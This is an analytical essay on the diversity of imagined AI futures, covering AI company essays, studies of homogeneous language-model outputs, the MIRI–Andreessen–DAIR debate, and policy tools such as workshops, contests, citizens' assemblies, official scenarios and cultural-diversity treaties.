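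When a powerful institution promotes a vision, it affects more than the number of visions in circulation. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study how science and politics shape each other, introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Their original examples came from governments and included the American "Atoms for Peace" campaign to promote peaceful nuclear power.

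Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies the idea to companies. He compares Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* with Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which came out a few weeks earlier, in September 2024. Altman's essay has about a thousand words and sounds like prophecy, while Amodei's is ten times as long and hedges like a scientific paper. Barkett nevertheless finds four moves in both:

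- The author shows restraint and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei criticises people who talk about AI like prophets, before predicting that it will cure most diseases and double the human lifespan.
- AI appears as the next stage of history. Altman places the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, as if nobody had decided to build it.
- The author admits a risk but quickly returns to the benefits.
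- The company seems indispensable to the good future, although neither author discusses competitors, investors or profits.

Barkett concludes that the essays close off other futures. The essays omit worlds in which AI develops more slowly or under different institutions, without refuting them.

"Foreclose" is a strong word for this, because every essay leaves out most possible futures and readers can find others elsewhere, for instance in *AI 2040* or in Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI as normal technology. An essay would foreclose other futures only if its readers stopped thinking of alternatives, and Barkett acknowledges that close reading cannot show how an audience responds. He also studies only two texts, and suggests that others study Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next.

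Barkett finds similarity mainly in how the authors argue, and two people can argue in the same way for different futures. Amodei hopes that liberal democracy will triumph permanently, in what he calls an "eternal 1991", and he spends many pages on what might slow progress down. Barkett thinks the shared rhetoric reflects the position both companies occupy, though he allows that imitation or market pressure may explain part of it.

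He also says that people outside the technical world, particularly in poorer countries, want other things from AI, including more caution, a fairer distribution of its benefits and local control. He bases this on earlier scholarship rather than a survey of his own, but his observation about authorship is easy to check. Amodei suggests that AI could raise incomes in sub-Saharan Africa to China's current level within a decade, so Africans benefit from his future without having designed it. In Moorosi's essay, the farmers run the markets themselves. The two hopes are compatible, since a rich country can have village markets. They would seem similar to someone who cared only about income, but very different to someone who cares about who makes the decisions.

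A poll asking whether people were worried or excited about AI would not test Barkett's claim, because two worried people may want opposite things. Asking people in several countries to describe a good ordinary day in 2050 would be a better test. Researchers would still have to sort the answers into groups, and they might well see more variety in the answers of people like themselves.

### What language models write

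People also ask language models, the systems behind chatbots, to imagine things. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gathered about 26,000 open-ended questions that users had put to a chatbot. Around 22 per cent involved hypothetical scenarios and 15 per cent asked for ideas. The researchers gave 100 of these questions to more than 70 models, 25 of which they discuss in detail, and collected 50 answers per question from each model. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers so they could score how similar any two answers were, with 1 as the highest score.

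When one model answered the same question 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, even though the settings allowed a lot of randomness. Answers from different models were almost as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same family, Qwen, gave an identical nine-word motto for a self-help page, but the researchers also found shared phrases in answers from unrelated companies' models. Someone who is unhappy with one chatbot's vision of the future may therefore gain little by asking another.

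The models do converge, but less than Jiang and colleagues' comparison suggests. They used pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which have a similarity of only about 0.1. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same question will always be closer than that, because they share a topic and a format. They looked instead at pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent above 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale only.

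The choice of distances matters a lot, because software that puts a river and a thief only about 0.3 apart will make nearly any set of answers look uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also had a language model read 750 metaphors about time, from 15 models, and record what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent; some answers made several comparisons. Among the answers that made only one, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, about the same as for the magazine articles with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, where one option was also far more common than the others.

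Time was one of the least diverse of the twelve topics the researchers tried, so answers on other topics may vary more. The most common idea also fell from 48 per cent of classifiable answers to about 35 per cent when the researchers told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid whatever most models would write. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

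Neither group has shown that people would give more varied answers. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and people might choose that comparison just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Both studies used general prompts, and neither was designed to test what models write about a future with AI. If the pattern carries over, models would probably give one dominant answer, perhaps cured diseases and cheap energy, and a long tail of rarer ones. The dominant answer could simply reflect what the most prominent humans have written. It would narrow people's own visions only if they adopted it, and *Artificial Hivemind* measures what models write, not what readers come to believe.

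The effect could be large if they did. If the abundance, catastrophe and ordinary change camps started out equal in size, and half the people in each adopted a chatbot's usual answer of abundance, the abundance camp would grow to two thirds of the people and the other two would shrink to a sixth each. With the distances used at the start, the index would fall from 0.222 to 0.147.

### A loud argument

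Public predictions about AI range from paradise to the end of humanity, so talk of a monoculture may surprise anyone who has followed the argument. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts from opposing camps. One is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments stop or strictly control its development. The others are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and a statement of DAIR's research philosophy. The paper examines what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, how the text fits AI into the history of technology, and how much it suggests people can still change.

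Current visions of AI differ sharply. MIRI puts survival first and wants an "off switch". Andreessen believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", imagines abundance that may spread to the stars, and sees regulation as the enemy. DAIR wants technology to be accountable to marginalised communities and wants those communities to be free to refuse a harmful system even if it works.

This is good evidence of disparity, but Oldenburg and Papyshev chose the three camps because the camps assess risk differently, so they could hardly have found agreement. They used only one text from each camp, so the comparison cannot show how many people share these views or how many other views exist. Their claim that each camp treats the path of technology as fixed fits the texts only loosely. MIRI wants governments to intervene, and Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves read DAIR as saying that people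 can reshape or reject AI.

Oldenburg and Papyshev review a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but their cultural, political and economic aims differed. A 2023 study by Bakiner examined 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act and found conflicting ideas about what AI is and how far law should guide it.

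Some critics think the dispute between AI's optimists and pessimists narrows the debate. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025), a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that people who see AI as a saviour and people who see it as a threat to humanity's existence both take superintelligence for granted, so the public discusses how to control such machines instead of what kinds of AI it wants. The paper cites $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research as a sign of where resources go. That is a lot of money, but we can't tell what share of funding it represents without knowing how much the other visions received.

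The index shows how their complaint and the impression of a deep divide can both be right. Suppose abundance and catastrophe each get 45 per cent of the attention, and slow, ordinary change gets 10 per cent. With the distances from the start of this section, where abundance and catastrophe are 0.2 apart, the index is about 0.12. Someone who cares most about how well people fare might put those two 0.9 apart, and ordinary change 0.4 from abundance and 0.6 from catastrophe, which would raise the index to about 0.23. The calculation does not include how loudly people argue. Variety is three in both cases, and balance is better than when abundance had 80 per cent, but ordinary change still gets little attention.

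The argument is also partly about forecasts. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that even in MIRI's account, AI could be a powerful force for good if its goals matched ours. If MIRI became convinced that superintelligence would be safe, it might disagree less with Andreessen. DAIR would still disagree with him, because their dispute is about who should decide what to build. A disagreement of that kind can add more to the diversity of visions than a more heated one over the probability of extinction.

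Knowing how narrow the debate is would not settle whether narrowness is bad in itself. People who complain about the narrowness generally object to something else. Jin and colleagues fear that replacing workers with AI will leave them poorer and less powerful. Barkett objects that the companies imagining everyone's future are not accountable to the public. Loi and colleagues want more attention for the harm that AI already does, and Jiang and colleagues worry about human creativity. Someone who saw no value in variety itself could share all these concerns.

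## Ways to keep many visions alive in debate and policy

People who object to a narrow debate for different reasons will want governments to respond in different ways, and will disagree about when governments have done enough.

| Position | What policy should do | When it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity has final value | Help people to go on holding different visions, and archive the abandoned ones, even when no decision needs them | Never, though it may deserve only a small budget |
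| Diversity is only useful | Keep the visions that might still change a decision | Once people have decided and are unlikely to reopen the matter |
| Diversity follows from liberty and plural values | Protect people's power to form, spread and contest visions, without counting the results | Never, even if everyone comes to agree |
| Diversity should give way to a shared vision | Agree on a minimum, such as avoiding catastrophe, and let the rest vary | Once the minimum is secure |

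An archive is the cheapest of these measures, but it suits instrumentalists better than those who think diversity has final value, who are the most likely to propose it. If diverse visions have value because somebody holds them, as the capsule examples suggested, an archive of forgotten visions preserves very little of that value. Instrumentalists can still consult it when circumstances change. Defenders of final value should prefer to spend the money on people, for instance on a journal or summer school where supporters of an unfashionable future can develop it.

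A government that acts for the sake of liberty has no reason to set a target for the number of visions in circulation. If the number fell from fifty to forty, it would ask whether anyone had lost the means to publish or had become afraid to disagree, and it would act only if someone had.

A minimal shared position can attract people who agree on little else. More than 900 people have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which opposes a race to replace humans with machines. They include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

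### Workshops

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day workshop on open-source AI, roughly, systems that anyone may use, study, change and share. Seventy-five people registered, most of them living in the United States: 41 from universities, 15 from nonprofits, 11 from industry, 7 from government and 1 from a foundation. On the second day, participants split into groups of seven to nine. Each group imagined the world its members wanted in ten years, then worked out what would have to happen first and what researchers still needed to find out.

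The organisers had expected the groups to converge, but they did so only on broad goals. The groups hoped for much the same world, with shared prosperity, social justice, democratic control of AI and a healthy environment, but disagreed about what open AI should be like in it. One group's list included both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and a proposal to keep systems closed where openness would endanger marginalised communities. Some participants wanted legal protection for developers who release open models, while others wanted developers to be liable for foreseeable harm. Participants also disagreed about whether openness is an end or only a means, as philosophers do about diversity.

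The differences appeared mainly when people had to propose rules, so a workshop that stopped after the first session would have missed most of them. The summary can also hide them, because Smith and colleagues print a single vision statement above their table of proposals, and a busy official might read only the statement.

Participants rarely argued openly, so the researchers inferred most of the disagreements from proposals that could not easily coexist. One of the lead organisers also led the analysis. The paper documents what people proposed, but it is not evidence that any developer or government acted on those proposals.

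Workshops are also expensive, and a grant paid for about a third of the participants to travel. The groups sometimes gave up technical detail so that everybody could follow, and Avin lists the time needed to teach non-experts among the main obstacles to such events. He sees more promise in realistic role-playing games, and his survey led to one called *Intelligence Rising*. A player who has to act for a government she dislikes may come to understand its hopes without sharing them.

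### Contests and commissioned futures

The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* of 2022 reached more people, attracting 144 teams from 44 countries, with 352 members in all. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, thought nearly all popular depictions of the future were grim and offered up to $100,000 for hopeful ones. Each team submitted a timeline of events up to 2045, two accounts of a day in someone's life, answers to a set of questions, and a picture, video or piece of music.

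The rules fixed much of the content. In every entry AGI had existed for at least five years, the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, and no major war had broken out. A team could not enter a world in which people had decided against AGI, or one in which AI had changed life as slowly as electricity did. The rules therefore limited disparity among the entries, though the contest could still produce great variety.

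Some entrants didn't find their own worlds believable. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, one said it was "extremely contrived" that AGI arrives so early in his story and that people handle it well enough to survive. He may still have wanted to live in that world. But a prize also encourages people to describe futures that nobody hopes for, and these add little if a vision's value depends on the people who hold it.

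Teamwork narrowed the range further. The Future of Life Institute says the seven academics behind "Core Central", a prizewinning entry, had to work out how to agree on one world. Entry was open, but second prize went to researchers from two Cambridge centres that study the future of AI and threats to humanity, according to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). The Future of Life Institute hoped the winning worlds would inspire real projects, but the number of entrants cannot show whether any did.

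An organisation can commission work on neglected visions. In August 2025 the nonprofit Foresight Institute published two scenarios, *AI Pathways*, through its Existential Hope programme. In one, people build powerful AI tools that they can control and that rarely act on their own. The other is based on "d/acc", the decentralised and defensive approach to technology that Vitalik Buterin supports. The institute chose these scenarios because people often mention both but seldom work out the details, so in Stirling's terms it was trying to improve balance.

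Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios, drawing on interviews and comments from separate groups of thirteen people for each. The institute also worked with Metaculus, a forecasting website, to turn milestones from the scenarios into questions, and offered $5,000 for the best comments. These questions make a vision easier to criticise because readers can say which step they doubt.

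One reader did so under the announcement. According to the scenario about tools, nearly every expert interviewed preferred such a future, at least in the near term. The reader had run a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum in which only one of 39 people voted to ban AI agents. A member of the project replied that most interviewees saw tools as an interim solution that would keep the option of AGI open, and that they might have answered differently about a permanent arrangement. Counting those interviewees as supporters of a world without AGI would overstate how much people disagree about the long-term goal.

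### Citizens' assemblies

Contests and interviews mostly attract people who already think about the future, whereas a citizens' assembly chooses its members by lottery. The members roughly match the population in age, sex and region. They hear evidence, discuss it in small groups and make recommendations.

Taiwan held a public deliberation in 2024 about online investment scams that used AI-generated videos of famous people. The government sent 200,000 text messages, and 447 people took part in online groups of about ten. Their topics included making platforms share liability for victims' losses. By the organisers' count, the final package had more than 85 per cent support across party lines, and the legislature changed the law within months. This is better evidence of influence than any workshop or contest described here offers, although legislators might have acted anyway. The question was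 also much narrower than asking what sort of world people want.

Assemblies are good at finding the minimum that people can agree on, and the organisers in Taiwan used software that highlights ideas acceptable to opposing groups. The same design can lose unusual visions. If one person in 200 hopes for a world that has refused some machines, the chance that a random assembly of 100 includes no one with that hope is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. With 447 members the chance falls to about 11 per cent, but a single supporter would still be in only one of the 44 or so groups.

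A larger assembly would help rare visions get heard, but it is cheaper to let their advocates speak as witnesses and to publish minority reports alongside the recommendations. The minority reports would be unnecessary if the only goal were a shared minimum, but someone who cared about liberty would insist on them.

### Several authors for official scenarios

Governments also write scenarios, and officials have at least once deliberately selected them for diversity. The UK Government built its first set in 2023 from five uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. Its foresight team removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition uses six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale. In principle that allows 15,625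 combinations, and the edition presents five.

The Government's chief scientific adviser wants departments to treat these scenarios as a "shared baseline". This could help prevent policies from clashing, as they might if the transport ministry planned for AI that replaces most drivers while the labour ministry planned for AI that replaces hardly anyone. But every department would then also miss whatever the authors missed. Departments use the scenarios widely, which suggests that officials find them helpful, but not that the scenarios improve policy.

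A rule could require departments to test major AI policies against the official set of scenarios and at least one other set that officials neither wrote nor commissioned. One suitable set is the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take ideas from scenarios by the oil company Shell, the research organisation RAND and climate scientists. Governments could also develop scenarios in partnership with a think tank, though a partner is less free than an independent group to embarrass them. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* grew out of work by a Canadian think tank with the office that serves the country's prime minister and cabinet.

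New authors may still think in the same way. Like the UK team, Özcan and colleagues consulted experts, used morphological analysis (combining uncertainties and discarding impossible mixtures), and ended up with five scenarios. If the second set is nearly the same as the first, officials may feel twice as confident without having learned much. A better rule would require the other authors to choose their own uncertainties.

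Even then, there would be more scenarios but not necessarily more visions. None of the UK's six uncertainties concerns what people want from life, and the scenarios are for testing policies, not for choosing a future. The rule could include visions by having each set of authors say which future they would prefer to live in and why.

### AI systems that keep the categories open

More people may soon ask a chatbot about possible futures than will ever read an official scenario. Much research on "pluralistic" AI tries to make a single model represent more people's values. *Model Plurality*, a 2024 position paper, instead proposed making models that differ from one another, so that new values could emerge. It warned that similar models could make people's basic concepts, as well as their opinions, more alike.

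The paper identifies data, architecture, training method and ecosystem as four places to intervene. For example, developers could train models on archives from different cultures, give them different architectures, or reward them for different kinds of answer. In the wider ecosystem, public money could help small developers survive. Such funding may achieve little without the other measures, since models from unrelated companies already tend to give similar answers to open-ended questions.

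This aim goes beyond preserving the visions people have now. Someone who thinks diversity is valuable in itself might welcome it for that reason, while an instrumentalist would ask what the new values are good for.

In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) argues that representing many values is not enough if somebody else has already fixed the categories. Mushkani calls this problem "ontological flattening", which happens when developers turn a contested, local meaning into a fixed technical category that appears neutral and is hard to challenge. All models simplify, and Mushkani accepts simplification when developers explain their choices, record dissent and let the people affected revise the categories.

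In one of Mushkani's cases, researchers worked with 30 community organisations for two years to train a model that draws public spaces. Participants began with 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as comfort and safety. People then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. The researchers turned these judgements into simple preferences by majority vote and trained the model on them. Evaluators chose its images more often than the original model's, but they judged many comparisons neutral. A neutral answer might mean that two spaces were equally good, that the better one depended on who was using it, or that a picture could not show what mattered. Converting such answers into a preference for one image loses this information.

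The UK scenarios could similarly hide differences between visions. A society that had refused some machines on principle would score low on "adoption", as would one that wanted the machines but could not afford them. A chatbot that sorted possible futures by growth, jobs and safety might offer fifty options without letting users say that the first society was getting what it wanted. Letting users add their own categories would be a first step.

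The evidence for this is thin. The three cases come from Mushkani's own projects and are about streets and squares. Mushkani also proposes a framework for auditing how open a system's categories are, but acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions.

### Treaties that protect diversity

Governments have already promised to protect other kinds of diversity. The preamble to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity begins with the "intrinsic value of biological diversity", then lists ecological, economic, aesthetic and other values. A preamble guides how lawyers read the rest of a treaty but creates no duties itself. The convention's articles require states to draw up national strategies, monitor important species and ecosystems, and set up protected areas, mostly "as far as possible and as appropriate". States keep the right to exploit their own natural resources. Almost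 every state has joined, but the United States has not.

The treaty treats seed banks and zoos mainly as a supplement to protecting species where they live. Likewise, it makes sense to use archives mainly as a supplement to keeping visions alive in the communities that still hope for them.

The reasons for protecting species apply less well to visions of AI. Nobody can bring back an extinct species, but a reader may revive a forgotten vision from a book. Visions can also rest on an error or an injustice, so anyone who protects them has to check for both, which conservationists don't need to do for a species.

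UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, defended a related kind of diversity in its 2001 Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity. The declaration calls cultural diversity "as necessary for humankind as biodiversity is for nature", because it is a source of exchange, innovation and creativity. This argument is about usefulness, but the declaration also ties the defence of diversity to human dignity, which is closer to the argument from liberty. Although not binding, it bars anyone from using cultural diversity as an excuse for violating human rights. Visions of the future need the same limit, so that a community could imagine a world where half the population serves the other half but could not demand help in building it.

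The 2005 UNESCO convention is binding and covers the diversity of "cultural expressions", such as films, books and music. It mainly confirms that states may support culture through subsidies, public broadcasting and similar measures. States must report on their measures every four years, and may take special steps to save expressions at risk of extinction. Many other duties only require them to try. Its fund for projects in poorer countries depends on voluntary contributions.

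A novel or film about life with AI is a cultural expression, so the convention supports a government's right to subsidise one. But that right also lets the government choose which works to fund, and it could use this to promote a single official future. The convention's reporting duty would be more useful to copy. Every few years, a government could report which visions it had consulted when making AI policy, who had written them, and what it had changed as a result.

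### Token variety, patrons and copies

That last item on the list would help expose token variety, where an official invites a farmer, a monk and a trade unionist to describe the futures they want, then carries on as planned. Mushkani distinguishes consultation, in which people only speak, from stronger arrangements in which they share in the design, can pause a project, or can appeal to a named official who must reply. A record that people spoke at a meeting doesn't prove they had any power. People who attend one unpaid meeting after another also eventually stop coming, so Mushkani would require payment, translation and a limited set of questions.

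Institutions can make diversity merely symbolic even when nobody intends it. Jin and colleagues developed an alternative vision, "AI for just work", and tried it out on generating synthetic medical images. A young researcher who adopted it would still have to get her papers past reviewers who mostly reward performance. Changing the criteria for reviews and grants might therefore do more for diverse visions than holding more workshops.

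Another risk is that someone who comes across one funder's projects separately might take them for independent signs of a lively debate. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* lists *AI Pathways*, the 2022 contest and *Tomorrow's AI*, a website with 13 more scenarios, among its sub-projects. The institute also wrote the preamble for a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026, according to its *Keep The Future Human* (2026), and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* opened with the same words two months later.

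None of this shows that the institute dictated what anyone wrote. The projects it supports envision different futures, since its contest required AGI while one of the *AI Pathways* scenarios does without it. But if one patron supports many visions, they may all disappear or change when the patron does. Several funders with different aims would be safer. A funder could also set a low minimum standard and draw lots among the proposals that meet it, which would leave less room for its own preferences.

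Language models make it easy to fake variety. A contest like the one in 2022 might now receive 144 entries written with two or three similar models. The names, places and plots could all differ while the assumptions about work, family and government stayed the same. An instrumentalist would only need to compare the ideas in the entries, whoever wrote them. Someone who thinks visions matter because people hold them would need to know whether anyone holds these. Interviewing entrants about what they would change in their world, and what they would refuse to give up, would test that better than software that tries to detect machine writing.

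### The cost of delay

All these measures take time. The UK Government had its first scenarios ready for officials in 2023 but did not publish them until April 2025, and by June 2026 it had replaced them because AI had changed so much.

Suppose a new rule would prevent £10 million of harm a month, and consulting more people would delay it by three months. The delay would cost £30 million. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the consultation leads to a rule worth £100 million more, the expected gain is only £20 million, and the government should not wait.

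It could instead adopt a provisional rule at once and consult afterwards. This resembles Mushkani's "provisional consensus", a decision with public reasons, a record of dissent and a way to revise it. If the provisional rule prevents 80 per cent of the harm, three months of consultation cost £6 million instead of £30 million. Consulting is then worthwhile as long as switching to the better rule would cost less than £70 million.

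The arrangement works only if officials would revise the rule, and people who benefit from a provisional rule will fight to keep it. It also does not work for permissions that nobody can withdraw, such as permission to release a model for anyone to download, because a government cannot recall the copies. In such cases, the government could refuse permission for the three months and decide after the consultation.
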